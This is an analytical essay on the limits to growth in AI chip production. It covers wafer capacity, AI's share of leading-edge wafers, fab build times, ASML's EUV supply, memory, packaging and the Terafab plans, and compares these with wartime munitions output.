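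Dividing capacity by the number of fabs gives a rough idea of their size. If 340 fabs and lines for 300 mm wafers share 9.7 million wafers a month, the average is about 28,500. The 227 high-volume 200 mm fabs average about 34,800, so a typical 300 mm plant may process fewer wafers than a 200 mm one. Each wafer is so much larger that it still produces about 1.8 times the silicon area. (The comparison is a little unfair to the 300 mm plants, because their number includes research and pilot lines.)

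The switch to 300 mm wafers was therefore an important way to get more chips from each fab. If an industry moves all its production from 200 mm to 300 mm over twenty years and processes the same number of wafers, its output grows about 4% a year. A wafer count would miss this growth, so totals have to be given in equivalents.

Little of the gain from larger wafers is still to come. SEMI gives 300 mm as the largest wafer diameter in production. Replacing every 200 mm fab with a 300 mm fab that processed as many wafers would raise the world's total capacity by about 29%, but it would add almost no capacity for AI chips, because the 200 mm fabs make power chips, sensors and analog chips on old processes, while leading-edge processors are already made on 300 mm wafers. Future growth in AI chip capacity will have to come from more fabs or more wafers per fab.

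### How AI chips outgrew the fabs

*AI Chip Sales*, a database by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates how many AI chips have been sold from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. It covers chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Because these chips differ greatly in computing power, Epoch converts them to "H100-equivalents". The H100 was Nvidia's most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and one of Google's newer TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3 H100s.

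The conversion uses the maximum number of 8-bit operations each chip can perform per second, so it doesn't account for differences in memory or in how well chips work together. The estimates are also uncertain, with the top of Epoch's 90% range about twice the bottom for most chips.

By early 2026 the world had accumulated AI chips equivalent to more than 15 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Epoch AI estimates that this stock had grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. Its older series, which covers only Nvidia, gives a factor of 2.3 a year since 2019, so rapid growth began well before the current boom.

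The computing power of new chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Epoch AI estimates that the stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025 and that the amount installed that year was 2.7 times that of 2024. If the stock rose from about 5 million to 15 million H100-equivalents, two-thirds of it was less than a year old. Installing 2.5 times as much in 2026 as in 2025 would bring the stock to about 40 million. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario published in 2025, predicted 100 million by December 2027. Reaching that would require growth at about the same rate in 2027.

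Part of the growth came from better chips. Epoch estimates that Nvidia and Google sold about 1.44 million AI chips in the first three quarters of 2023 and about 4.21 million in the same months of 2024. That was 2.9 times as many chips, with 3.4 times the total computing power. The average chip was only about 15% more powerful, so most of the increase came from making more chips.

Google's recent sales are similar. Shipments of its TPUs through its partner Broadcom rose about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000, while their total computing power doubled, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The average chip was therefore about 20% more powerful. A more powerful chip may contain more silicon, so this improvement could have required extra wafers too.

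Fab construction could not have tripled the world's output of advanced wafers in a year, so to explain where the AI chips came from, we need to know how many wafers they used.

### AI's share of leading-edge wafers

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how Epoch estimated the share of leading-edge wafers used for AI chips in 2024 and 2025. Leading-edge here means processes of 3 to 5 nanometres, which are used to make all the main American AI chips. To estimate total production, Epoch divides TSMC's reported revenue from these processes by an assumed price per wafer, typically $20,000 for 3 nm and $17,500 for 5 nm. It then adds about a ninth for other manufacturers, assuming TSMC has 90% of the market. To get AI's share, it estimates how many wafers Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD needed for their AI chips, based on the size of each chip and the proportion that work.

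The four companies used only about 11% of leading-edge wafers in both years, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). A separate Epoch AI analysis gives about 12% for 2025. The rest went into phones, personal computers, networking equipment and other products. Packaging and high-bandwidth memory, which go almost entirely to AI chips, limited AI chip production more than wafer supply did.

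AI's share of wafers at these processes taken together stayed the same in 2025 while the total grew, so AI chip output grew without taking wafers from phones. Epoch's quarterly estimates add up to about 2.5 million leading-edge wafers in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025, an increase of 53%. At a constant share, the AI companies also got about 53% more wafers.

The total computing power of new AI chips grew 2.7-fold that year. If the wafer estimates are right, the average AI wafer yielded about 75% more computing power than the year before. Better designs explain some of this, and a change in the mix of products might explain some too. Epoch counts the H20, a chip that Nvidia slowed to comply with American export rules for China, as 0.15 of an H100. Selling fewer such chips would raise the average without any technical progress.

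The 53% is hard to reconcile with SEMI's forecast that advanced capacity would grow 15% in 2025. They differ partly because SEMI measures capacity while Epoch measures production, which can grow faster than capacity when new lines are filling up. Manufacturers can also convert lines from older processes to advanced ones. TSMC planned to add only about 4% to its total capacity in 2025, but Epoch estimates that 3 and 5 nm wafers rose from 17% to 23% of the wafers it shipped.

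Epoch may also have overestimated the growth. It assumes that prices stayed constant, so if TSMC charged more per wafer in 2025, it would have counted some of the extra revenue as extra wafers. Epoch's total for 3 nm wafers in 2025 is about 8% higher than the total from SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm. Growth had slowed by the end of 2025, when quarterly production was about 30% higher than a year earlier.

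AI's share depends on which wafers count as leading-edge. The 11% in 2025 corresponds to about 35,000 wafers a month out of roughly 320,000. SEMI counts capacity at 7 nm and below as advanced, which came to 982,000 wafers a month, and AI chips would have used less than 4% of that. The gap between the two totals seems too large for TSMC's 7 nm lines alone to explain, so SEMI probably includes many lines at other companies that Epoch's method leaves out. Few of those lines could switch quickly to making Nvidia's chips.

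AI's share of TSMC's 3 nm process is much higher. SemiAnalysis put it at about 60% for 2026 and 86% for 2027, according to a second-hand report by the market commentary site ksinq (2026). About 37% of the wafers in Epoch AI's total for 2025 were 3 nm. If that proportion held in 2026, AI would take at least 22% of leading-edge wafers that year, even if it used no 5 nm wafers. Epoch AI also expects the share to rise, because Nvidia's Rubin generation is moving to 3 nm.

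AI companies can raise their share of wafers by paying more. If a 5 nm wafer costs $17,500 and yields 50 working processors, which Nvidia sells in finished form for $25,000 each, one wafer leads to $1.25 million in sales. The memory, packaging and other parts are expensive, but doubling the wafer price would add only $350 to the cost of each chip. A company that makes phone processors would find such an increase much harder to absorb.

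### How long AI can take wafers from other products

Suppose AI chips use 10% of leading-edge wafers, leading-edge capacity grows 14% a year, and AI companies double the number of wafers they use every year. To begin with, assume that the chips themselves don't improve. AI's share after *t* years is then

*share = 0.10 × (2 / 1.14)^t*

It reaches 100% at *t* = ln 10 / ln(2 / 1.14) ≈ 4.1 years. The table shows the number of wafers each year, starting from a total of 100.

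| Year | All leading-edge wafers | Wafers for AI | AI's share | Wafers for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 10% | 90 |
| 1 | 114 | 20 | 18% | 94 |
| 2 | 130 | 40 | 31% | 90 |
| 3 | 148 | 80 | 54% | 68 |
| 4 | 169 | 160 | 95% | 9 |

AI chip output grows sixteenfold in four years, although capacity grows only 69%. After that, output can grow no faster than capacity, so its growth falls from 100% a year to 14%.

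The result is more sensitive to some assumptions than to others. Each row below changes one of them.

| Assumption | Years until AI uses every leading-edge wafer |
|---|---|
| Original example | 4.1 |
| Capacity grows 25% a year, as in Davidson's estimate | 4.9 |
| AI starts with 25% of the wafers | 2.5 |
| AI starts with 4% of the wafers | 5.7 |
| Each wafer yields 28% more computing power every year, and AI companies double computing power instead of wafers | 7.3 |

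Building fabs almost twice as fast delays the limit by less than ten months, while improving the chips delays it by more than three years. The 28% in the last row is Davidson's figure for recent growth in FLOP per dollar, converted to a yearly rate.

A case closer to current conditions would start with AI using 22% of the leading-edge wafer supply and have AI computing power grow 2.5-fold a year. If computing power per wafer rises 28% a year, AI uses up the leading-edge supply in 2.8 years. If it rises 75% a year, as the estimates for 2025 imply, this takes 6.7 years. Starting from 2026, AI would reach the limit between about 2029 and 2033, if buyers keep paying and packaging and memory keep up.

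AI chips could not take every wafer. Data centres also need ordinary processors and networking chips, many of them made on the same advanced processes, and governments might protect supplies for other uses. Growth in AI chip production would therefore slow before their share of wafers reached 100%.

How Davidson's 22% applies to a takeoff depends on the share of leading-edge wafers that AI chips already use at wake-up. If they still used only a tenth, companies could in principle increase AI chip output tenfold without building any new processor fabs, and the rate of fab construction would matter little for the first few years. If they already used most of the wafers, AI chip output could grow only about as fast as fabs could expand.

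The example also suggests that the limit could arrive with little warning. In the second year, buyers outside AI still get as many wafers as they did at the start, because new capacity makes up for what AI takes. Two years later they get a tenth as many. Construction of fabs to ease the shortage would have to start before most of those buyers noticed it.

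## How long a fab takes to build, and what else limits the pace

A new fab takes about a year and a half to build in Taiwan and about three years in the United States, and then needs more time to reach full output. Companies can build many fabs at once, so how fast the industry can grow also depends on how many new fabs the existing industry can equip and staff in the time it takes to build one.

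### From an empty site to full production

A chipmaker first has to find a suitable site. VerWey (2021) describes the requirements in *No Permits, No Fabs*, a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. A modern fab uses around five million gallons of water a day, and a leading-edge one can use as much electricity in a year as 50,000 homes. The site should also be close to an airport, suppliers and skilled workers, on ground that hardly vibrates. The last requirement is somewhat flexible, since Japan and Taiwan have many fabs despite frequent earthquakes.

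The next stage, permitting, can take 12–18 months for larger American fabs, according to a 2017 report by the US president's science advisers cited in CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction*.

Builders then put up the shell, which VerWey estimates accounts for 20–40% of the capital cost of a fab on a new site. The chipmaker Texas Instruments excavated more than two million cubic yards of earth and poured more than 240,000 cubic yards of concrete for its site in Sherman, Texas. The shell contains the clean room, where filters keep the air almost free of dust.

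Installing the machines is slow too, especially the lithography machines that project patterns onto wafers. The most advanced ones use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML makes them. An EUV machine fills 40 freight containers. ASML assembles it in the Netherlands, takes it apart, flies it to the customer, then rebuilds and tests it. Dylan Patel, the head of SemiAnalysis, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in March 2026 that this takes many months.

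Once the machines work, engineers have to qualify the production line. They run test wafers and adjust the process until enough of the dies work, and customers check the chips. The company then raises output by adding machines and improving the yield, which can take another year or more. Suppose a fab makes its first wafers after two years and its output then rises steadily to full capacity over the next year. By the end of the third year, it has produced as much as a fab that opened at full capacity after two and a half years.

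### Build times by country

Using SEMI's database, VerWey found that about 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days, or a little over 22 months, from the start of construction to the start of production. This excludes the time needed to get permits beforehand and to reach full output afterwards.

| Region | Average days from construction start to production |
|---|---|
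| Japan | 584 |
| South Korea | 620 |
| Taiwan | 654 |
| Europe and the Middle East | 690 |
| China | 701 |
| Americas | 736 |
| Southeast Asia | 781 |

The slowest region took only about a third longer to build a fab than the fastest, but the averages changed over time. American fabs took an average of 665 days in the 1990s and 918 in the 2010s, while the number of projects fell from 55 to 22. The number of projects in China rose from 14 to 95 over the same period, and the average time there fell from 747 days in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s. Practice may make construction faster, but with only 22 American projects in the 2010s, a few slow ones could have raised the average considerably.

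Larger fabs did not take much longer to build. For fabs with a capacity of at least 100,000 wafers a month, average build times by region ranged from 655 to 731 days, close to the average for fabs of all sizes. Chipmakers trying to expand quickly could therefore build larger fabs as well as more of them, if they could get enough machines.

These averages are probably too low for the most recent decade, because VerWey counted only fabs that had started production by December 2020. This omits slow projects that were still under construction and any that companies had abandoned. He also left out expansions of existing fabs, which are probably quicker because the company already has a site and a trained workforce.

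VerWey found that fabs in the Americas took five months longer to build than those in Japan, measured from the start of construction. Permits obtained before then can't explain that difference, although he partly blames American permitting rules for the slow pace of American construction. Exyte, which designs and builds fabs, puts the total time, including permits and design, at about 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* reports that Exyte attributes the gap to permits and to American builders not working around the clock.

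Builders' experience probably matters too. McKinsey's *Semiconductor fabs* notes that the United States had seen no large-scale fab construction for more than twenty years, so few American builders know how to build one.

TSMC's recent projects show a similar difference between countries. It started building its first fab in Arizona in 2021 and its first in Kumamoto, Japan, in 2022, and both began volume production in late 2024. However, the Arizona fab uses a much more advanced process, so location may not account for the whole difference.

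Texas Instruments broke ground at Sherman in 2022 and opened its first fab there in December 2025, according to Bach, in *Texas Instruments opens first semiconductor factory at massive Sherman site*. A second fab was already largely in place, and the company said it could quickly begin production there if demand rose. A company can avoid much of the delay by building the shell early, at a fraction of the full cost, and waiting to buy the machines until it needs them. But if every chipmaker did this, they would all want machines at the same time.

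### From build time to growth rate

Davidson found estimates of two to five years for building a fab. He then assumed that the number of fabs could double in the time it takes to build one, which gives a growth rate of

*g = ln 2 / T*

where *T* is the build time in years. Two years gives 35% and five years gives 14%. VerWey's average of 682 days would give 37%, and Exyte's 38 months for an American fab would give 22%.

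The build time should include the period when a fab's production is still rising to full output. In the earlier example, including that year increases *T* from 2 years to 2.5 and lowers growth from 35% to 28%.

The assumption of doubling matters just as much, and Davidson himself thought it seemed aggressive. He imagined each existing fab using its expertise to help build another while new workers trained to run it. A more general formula replaces the one new fab with *k* new fabs for each existing one:

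*g = ln(1 + k) / T*

| Build time | *k* = 0.5 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 20% | 35% | 55% |
| 3 years | 14% | 23% | 37% |
| 5 years | 8% | 14% | 22% |

With a three-year build time, the range from 14% to 37% comes entirely from different values of *k*. A country could cut its build time by a third and still grow no faster if *k* also fell, for example because builders and equipment suppliers couldn't keep up.

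*k* has been much lower in recent years. The number of 300 mm fabs has grown about 7% a year, or 23% over three years, so *k* has been about 0.23. Chipmakers were cautious about investing then, so they could have built more. But with about 340 existing fabs and lines and a three-year build time, Davidson's assumption would require almost 90 openings in the first year, while SEMI expects 23 in 2027.

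The formula also assumes that companies build in batches, starting all the new fabs at once and finishing them together. If they instead spread the starts evenly, and only finished fabs can help with new ones, the growth rate satisfies

*g = (k / T) × e^(−gT)*

The last term appears because companies started the fabs opening today *T* years ago, when fewer fabs existed to support them. With *k* = 1 and *T* = 3, growth is 19% instead of 23%. So even if every existing fab could supply the staff and equipment for one new fab every three years, the number of fabs would take longer than three years to double.

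Suppose staff are the scarcest input, and a fab with 1,000 experienced workers can run with 500. A new fab needs 500 experienced workers to train the rest of its staff. Each existing fab can then staff one new fab, so *k* is 1. It stays at 1 if the new workers are fully trained by the time the next round of fabs opens. If training takes twice as long as construction, the second round will be short of experienced workers and *k* will fall.

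The industry also needs enough machines. The supply of EUV machines is the easiest of these limits to measure, because only one company makes them.

### How fast ASML can make EUV machines

ASML shipped 44 standard EUV machines in 2025 and plans to make about 65 in 2026. In July, ASML (2026) said it planned to raise capacity by 30% for 2027 and was looking into another 30% for 2028. That would mean about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026).

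Customers now want more machines than ASML can deliver, so its plans are better evidence about the limits of supply than most of the industry's sales history. In October the company said its planned output for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand. Some customers were already interested in ordering machines for 2029 and 2030.

Chipmakers keep using EUV machines for many years, so wafer capacity depends on the installed stock rather than on one year's deliveries. Dylan Patel estimated that chipmakers had 250–300 of them in early 2026. The table starts from the middle of that range, on the assumption that chipmakers retire no machines.

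| Year | EUV machines made | Installed at the end of the year | Instantaneous growth of installed stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 44 | 275 | – |
| 2026 | 65 | 340 | 21% |
| 2027 | 85 | 425 | 22% |
| 2028 | 110 | 535 | 23% |

These rates are close to Davidson's 22%, and they come from a supplier that is struggling to meet demand. But they are only a rough guide to wafer output. New machines work faster than old ones, and ASML also sells upgrades for existing machines. However, newer processes tend to need more EUV steps per wafer, and memory makers are using EUV more. Machines also take time to install, so each year's deliveries affect output only after a delay.

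ASML would have to keep raising its yearly output to sustain this growth. If output stayed at 110 a year after 2028, growth in the installed stock would fall to 19% in 2029 and 16% in 2030.

The increases planned so far may also be easier than later ones. ASML said on its July call that it could achieve them by making better use of existing buildings, without new clean rooms, according to StatementDog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). It had once planned capacity for 90 standard EUV machines a year by 2025–26, twice as many as it shipped in 2025, so it may have prepared some of this capacity years ago. Growth beyond 2028 could depend on new factories at ASML and its suppliers.

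Dylan Patel expects ASML's production of lithography machines to become the main limit on AI computing power by 2028 or 2029. Each machine needs about 18 extremely precise mirrors from the German optics company Zeiss, so ASML would need almost 2,000 mirrors a year to make 110 machines. Patel guesses that Zeiss has fewer than a thousand people working on the mirrors. Cymer, a San Diego company that ASML owns, makes the light source. The machine's moving stages must position the wafer and the pattern to within about a nanometre.

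But he also says that ASML and Zeiss have not tried to expand as fast as possible, because they expect less growth in demand than AI companies do. His own forecast looked too low within months. In March he expected 80 machines in 2027 and slightly more than 100 a year by 2030, even with very aggressive expansion. By July ASML was considering 110 for 2028. So at least part of the apparent physical limit was doubt about demand, and nobody knows how many more machines ASML could make if it were certain of selling them all.

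The price of EUV machines is unlikely to hold back orders. Dylan Patel estimates that making a gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin chips, enough for a very large data centre, takes about 3.5 EUV machines running for a year. Those machines would cost about $1.2 billion, compared with roughly $50 billion for the data centre and its contents.

### How many machines a fab needs

His calculation starts from the number of EUV exposures. A 3 nm wafer goes through about 70 lithography steps, 20 of which use EUV. A gigawatt of Rubin chips takes about 55,000 of these wafers, or 1.1 million EUV exposures. Adding 5 nm wafers and about 170,000 DRAM wafers brings the total to roughly 2 million exposures, so nearly half of the EUV work is for parts other than the main processor.

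He assumes that a machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and works 90% of the time:

*75 × 24 × 365 × 0.9 ≈ 590,000 exposures a year*

Each EUV machine can therefore make about 49,000 exposures a month. A fab with capacity for 50,000 wafers a month, each needing 20 exposures, would need about 20 machines. Live in the Future's *Semiconductor Math* cites a 2018 ASML rule of one machine for every 45,000 wafers a month at each EUV step, which gives a similar total of 22 machines for the same fab.

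A fab equipped entirely with new machines should need fewer than 20. Tom's Hardware gives the current model's speed as 230 wafers an hour, three times Dylan Patel's figure, and the next model's as 260. At 230 an hour with the same 90% availability, the fab would need only about seven machines, but fabs probably can't sustain that speed in ordinary production.

By Dylan Patel's figures, the 65 EUV machines ASML plans to make in 2026 could support about 160,000 extra 3 nm wafers a month if they all went to processor fabs. SEMI expected the industry to add 178,000 wafers a month of advanced capacity that year. The two numbers are close even though SEMI's includes 7 nm lines, which need far less EUV, and memory makers take some of ASML's machines.

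If EUV machines ran short, chipmakers could still increase production by making AI chips on 7 nm processes with older deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, as Chinese companies do. Dylan Patel thinks this could happen if computing power became valuable enough, but he expects the chips to be far less efficient. Modern AI models run across many chips, and moving data between chips is much slower than moving it within one, so when each chip can do less, more of the work has to cross the slow connections. Buyers would get some extra computing power, but much less than they would expect from the number of additional wafers. ASML also has to expand its production of DUV machines, since even a 3 nm wafer needs them for most of its lithography steps. It plans the same 30% increase for immersion DUV machines in 2027.

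### Memory, packaging and data centres

AI processors need memory, and Dylan Patel estimates that a gigawatt of Rubin chips takes about three times as many DRAM wafers as 3 nm logic wafers. One reason is that high-bandwidth memory uses about three times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM, according to the newsletter article *Which AI Bottleneck Matters Most Right Now?* by upcurious, who expects the ratio to approach four with the next generation, HBM4.

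Each extra gigabyte of HBM therefore takes wafers that could have made about three gigabytes of ordinary memory. Memory makers could still shift more wafers to HBM, because upcurious expects AI to use only about 20% of the world's DRAM wafers in 2026. But phone and computer makers would face shortages well before AI chips used all of them.

New memory fabs will not add much supply for a while. SEMI expects total memory capacity to grow by only about 100,000 wafers a month in 2027. Even if all of that were DRAM, it would be enough for only about seven more gigawatts of Rubin chips a year. By comparison, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wants 52 gigawatts a year for his company alone by the end of the decade, according to Dylan Patel.

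According to upcurious, the immediate problem for memory makers is that they have nowhere to put the additional machines they would need. Yet Tom's Hardware reports that ASML expects its equipment sales to memory makers to rise about 75% in 2026. On the July call, ASML attributed the growth partly to new capacity and partly to newer memory processes that need more lithography steps. Some of the machines must therefore be improving existing lines, which fits SEMI's forecast that spending will rise sharply while the number of wafers grows little.

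Packaging seems easier to expand. Dylan Patel says TSMC's CoWoS packaging was the main constraint a couple of years before he spoke, followed by power and data centres. All of these have shorter lead times than fabs, and he considers CoWoS a much simpler process than making the chips. The constraint has since moved back to memory and processor wafers. It could move again if a new generation of chips needs a different kind of packaging.

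In a 2024 forecast of how far AI training could grow by 2030, Epoch AI also expected packaging and memory to limit chip supply more than wafers would. Its central estimate was that the industry could supply the equivalent of 100 million H100s for AI training by 2030, with a range from 20 million to 400 million.

The world's stock of AI chips has grown quickly since then, passing the equivalent of 15 million H100s by early 2026. If it doubled every year, which is slower than its recent growth, it would reach 100 million in late 2028. This stock also runs finished models for users, so it isn't directly comparable to Epoch AI's range, but the lower end of that range now looks too pessimistic. Epoch AI's expectation about packaging and memory was right for 2024 and 2025, but processor wafers have since become scarce too.

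Data centres should be a smaller obstacle to using new chips. *Thoughts on the AI buildout* gives a build time of about two years for data centres of a gigawatt or more, while Dylan Patel says that data centres take less than a year and that Amazon has built some in eight months. Size probably explains some of the difference. Either way, a data centre usually takes less time to build than a fab.

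### Builders and engineers

Fab construction also competes with data centres for workers. Dwarkesh Patel and Dean note that a 1.2-gigawatt data centre in Abilene, Texas, has more than 5,000 workers. At that ratio, building 100 gigawatts at once would take about 417,000 people. The United States has about 800,000 electricians and 8 million construction workers, so Patel and Dean expect higher pay to attract enough people for at least the next few years.

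Chipmakers can draw electricians from office construction to fab construction fairly quickly by paying more, but they can't immediately increase the number of engineers who have brought a 2 nm production line up to a good yield. Hiring one from a rival doesn't add to the industry's total.

Automation might reduce the number of operators fabs need, and AI might eventually shorten training. Without these changes, the industry's best source of experienced staff is its existing fabs, so it can expand faster if it has already been growing. In the United States, by contrast, fab construction slowed for years and people with the right experience became scarce.

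### Terafab: what Musk has announced and what is under construction

The most ambitious fab plan of 2026 is Elon Musk's Terafab, which he announced in March. The plant would make 2 nm chips, starting with 100,000 wafers a month and eventually reaching 1 million, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). It would also make memory and package the chips. Fortune (2026) reports that the long-term aim is to supply a terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) of computing power a year. Musk argued that existing chipmakers were expanding too slowly for his companies' needs.

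One million wafers a month would be about twice the capacity SEMI expected worldwide at 2 nm and below in 2028. By Dylan Patel's figures, the plant would need about 400 EUV machines if each wafer needed 20 EUV exposures. That is more than chipmakers had installed worldwide in early 2026, and more than ASML plans to make from 2026 to 2028. Even if every machine ran at 230 wafers an hour, the plant would need about 130 machines, which would take ASML two years to make at its 2026 rate.

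The terawatt target is further out of reach. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, it would require 3,500 EUV machines, which would take ASML more than thirty years to make at 110 a year. It also doesn't match the target of one million wafers a month. That is 12 million wafers a year, enough for about 220 gigawatts of Rubin processors even if the plant made no memory. Musk's own chips could differ from Nvidia's, but they would have to use several times as much power per wafer to reach a terawatt.

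The planned spending is much smaller than these targets would require. Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, told Grimes County, Texas, in May that it would invest $55 billion and might raise this to $119 billion, according to Jalopnik's *SpaceX And Tesla Are Building A Massive New Factory* (2026). SEMI's forecast for 2028 implies that adding advanced capacity takes roughly $385,000 of equipment for each wafer produced per month. At that price, even if the full $119 billion went to equipment, it would add capacity for about 310,000 wafers a month.

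The first phase is smaller still. Fox 26 Houston's *Gov. Greg Abbott announces $16.8 billion SpaceX chip manufacturing plant in Texas* reports an initial investment of more than $16.8 billion and 3,000 jobs. At the same rough cost per wafer of monthly capacity, that would pay for at most about 44,000 wafers a month. The number of jobs suggests a similar size. TSMC has about 64 employees for every 1,000 wafers of monthly capacity, and at that ratio 3,000 people could run about 47,000 wafers a month.

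The announced floor area of about 100 million square feet is for the finished complex. Planning documents allow for up to four phases, according to NTN24's *¿Qué es Terafab?*, and only the first has started.

It is unclear how far even that phase has progressed. The Dodge Construction Network, which tracks building projects, counted it as the largest American non-residential project to start in October, according to Origo's *Megkezdődött Elon Musk gigantikus chipgyárának építése, ez lehet a világ legnagyobb épülete* (2026). But KXXV's *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance* gives a construction window that opened only on December 1, and county officials were still reviewing permits at that point. Work on a smaller research fab at Tesla's site in Austin began in April.

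The construction window runs to the end of 2028. If the project took the 2010s American average of 918 days, starting December 1, it would produce its first wafers around June 2029. It might go faster, since Musk is willing to spend heavily and has Intel as a partner, or slower, since his companies have never run a leading-edge fab. Musk has also ruled out letting TSMC operate the plant, which was TSMC's condition for cooperating, although he might still lease part of it to TSMC.

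## How fast other industries grew when demand was almost unlimited

Nobody has ever tried to expand chip production at any price. Even in 2026, chipmakers are holding back because they fear a glut, so their past growth doesn't show how fast they would build without that fear. Other industries have come closer to unlimited demand. Governments in the Second World War would buy almost any weapon their factories could make, which is why Davidson looked at munitions. In peacetime, solar panel makers and Chinese chipmakers have expanded quickly with state support, although neither could sell unlimited amounts.

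### Munitions output from 1940 to 1944

Davidson found that wartime munitions output mostly grew 20–45% a year, and as fast as 80% in the United States, where munitions had been a much smaller part of the economy. Raymond Goldsmith, an economist who had worked at the US War Production Board, published estimates in 1946 that give very similar rates. *Resource mobilization for World War II* (Harrison, 1988) reproduces his estimates. Goldsmith valued every country's weapons at 1944 American prices, so wartime inflation does not raise the growth rates. The table converts his figures to instantaneous rates.

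| | Output in 1940 ($ billion) | Output in 1944 ($ billion) | 1940–41 | 1941–42 | 1942–43 | 1943–44 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.5 | 42 | 110% | 149% | 64% | 10% | 83% |
| Japan | 1 | 6 | 69% | 41% | 41% | 29% | 45% |
| United Kingdom | 3.5 | 11 | 62% | 33% | 20% | 0% | 29% |
| Soviet Union | 5 | 16 | 53% | 30% | 20% | 13% | 29% |
| Germany | 6 | 17 | 0% | 35% | 46% | 23% | 26% |
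| All of these and Canada | 17 | 93.5 | 50% | 64% | 44% | 13% | 43% |

A rate of 149% means American output multiplied by 4.4 in one year. The early figures are rough because Goldsmith rounded them heavily. His numbers imply that American output rose 9.3-fold from 1941 to 1944, while Harrison (1989), in *A volume index of the total munitions output of the United Kingdom*, gives 6.7-fold, which would reduce average growth over those three years from 74% to 63%.

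Output in all the countries together grew an average of 43% a year, but the United States accounted for more than half of the increase. Output in the other countries grew 30% a year.

In most countries growth was fastest at the beginning. Harrison's quarterly index of British army equipment, aircraft and warships, weighted by the number of people making them, shows this more clearly. Output grew 91% in the first year of the war (again as an instantaneous rate), 42% in the second, 40% in the third and 10% in the fourth. It peaked in early 1944 at 6.5 times its level in the last quarter of 1939, then fell.

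Britain ran short of workers. Officials drew up a national manpower budget about every six months, and they invariably had to cut the munitions ministries' plans to fit it. The United States never had a general labour shortage, but its economic mobilization peaked in November 1943, according to *The economic consequences of U.S. mobilization for the Second World War* (Field, 2025). Mobilization stopped growing because the country had by then built up much of what it needed to invade France.

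The fastest growth also came after years of preparation. Britain began rearming in 1935, and the weight of aircraft it completed each quarter rose almost fivefold between early 1938 and the end of 1939. Fighter output surged in 1940. Harrison reports that the surge may have owed more to the factories and aircraft designs already in place than to Lord Beaverbrook, the new minister for aircraft production, whom many people credited.

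Scherner and Streb (2017) studied the audits of six German aircraft firms and found that the crucial policy changes came before the war, years before Albert Speer, who has a similar reputation, became armaments minister in 1942. After those changes, output grew continuously through experience and investment. For chips, this suggests that production in the first years after wake-up would depend mostly on fabs that companies had started building before it.

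### The problem of counting different weapons

Munitions statistics have the same weakness as chip revenue, because the products kept changing. A Stirling bomber weighed eleven times as much as a Spitfire fighter but took only five times as many hours to build. As Britain shifted toward bombers, the total weight of the aircraft it built overstated the growth in production. From early 1942 to early 1944, that weight rose 105%, but a version adjusted for working hours rose 92%.

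Price changes can make growth in output look faster or slower than it was. The official Soviet index of munitions output followed the value of weapons rather than their volume, so it grossly understated growth as weapons got cheaper, according to Harrison (1990), *The Volume of Soviet Munitions Output, 1937–1945*.

None of the British or American figures fully captures improvements in quality. Field gives the example of the B-29 bomber, which cost about three times as much as the B-24. If a B-29 was worth three B-24s, the higher price involved no inflation. But the government was the only buyer, so no market price could show how much more a B-29 was worth. Davidson avoids some of this problem by separating growth in the number of chips from improvements in each chip, since engineers can measure how many operations a chip performs.

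### Workers and factories taken from civilian production

Early growth was easier in Germany and Britain because both had unemployed workers when they began to rearm. The Soviet Union had no unemployment, and by the late 1930s its economy was so overstretched that it had to take resources from household consumption, yet its munitions output still grew 29% a year. *Learning by Necessity* (Ilzetzki, 2023) reports that US output surged after Pearl Harbor even though the economy was already close to full employment. Spare labour therefore wasn't essential, as long as a government could move people from other work.

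Military spending rose from 1% of national income in 1940 to 47% in 1943 in America, and from 7% in 1938 to 57% in 1943 in Britain. Growth had to slow as these shares approached their limits.

Chip sales were less than 1% of the world's economic output in 2025, so the industry could attract far more money and general labour. But the war economies could also hire people who already had most of the relevant skills. A machinist who made car parts could learn to make aircraft parts fairly quickly. Chipmakers have no comparable industry to hire experienced process engineers from.

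Governments converted factories as well as moving workers. American carmakers stopped making civilian cars in early 1942 and made military vehicles, engines and aircraft parts instead. Soviet planners had spread defence orders across civilian industry before the war, so many factories were ready to switch immediately.

Davidson discounted the munitions figures mainly because ordinary factories can't be refitted to make leading-edge chips, and because the chip supply chain is more complex. The first reason applies to building fabs but applies less to making AI chips, because a leading-edge fab that makes phone processors can switch to AI processors, much as a car plant switched to tanks, and with less new equipment. While AI chips are displacing other chips, wartime munitions growth may therefore be a better comparison for AI chip production than for fab construction.

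Britain's munitions output grew quickly while the military was taking a larger share of the economy, then almost stopped growing after 1942. AI chip production could slow in the same way once it has displaced most other chip production.

### New factories paid for by governments

The American government also paid for many new plants, so conversion doesn't explain all of the growth. By Field's estimate, government-owned plant and equipment equalled about 8% of private manufacturing capital in 1941 and 50% in 1944. If private capital stayed roughly level, government-owned capital grew more than sixfold in three years, or 61% a year, continuously compounded.

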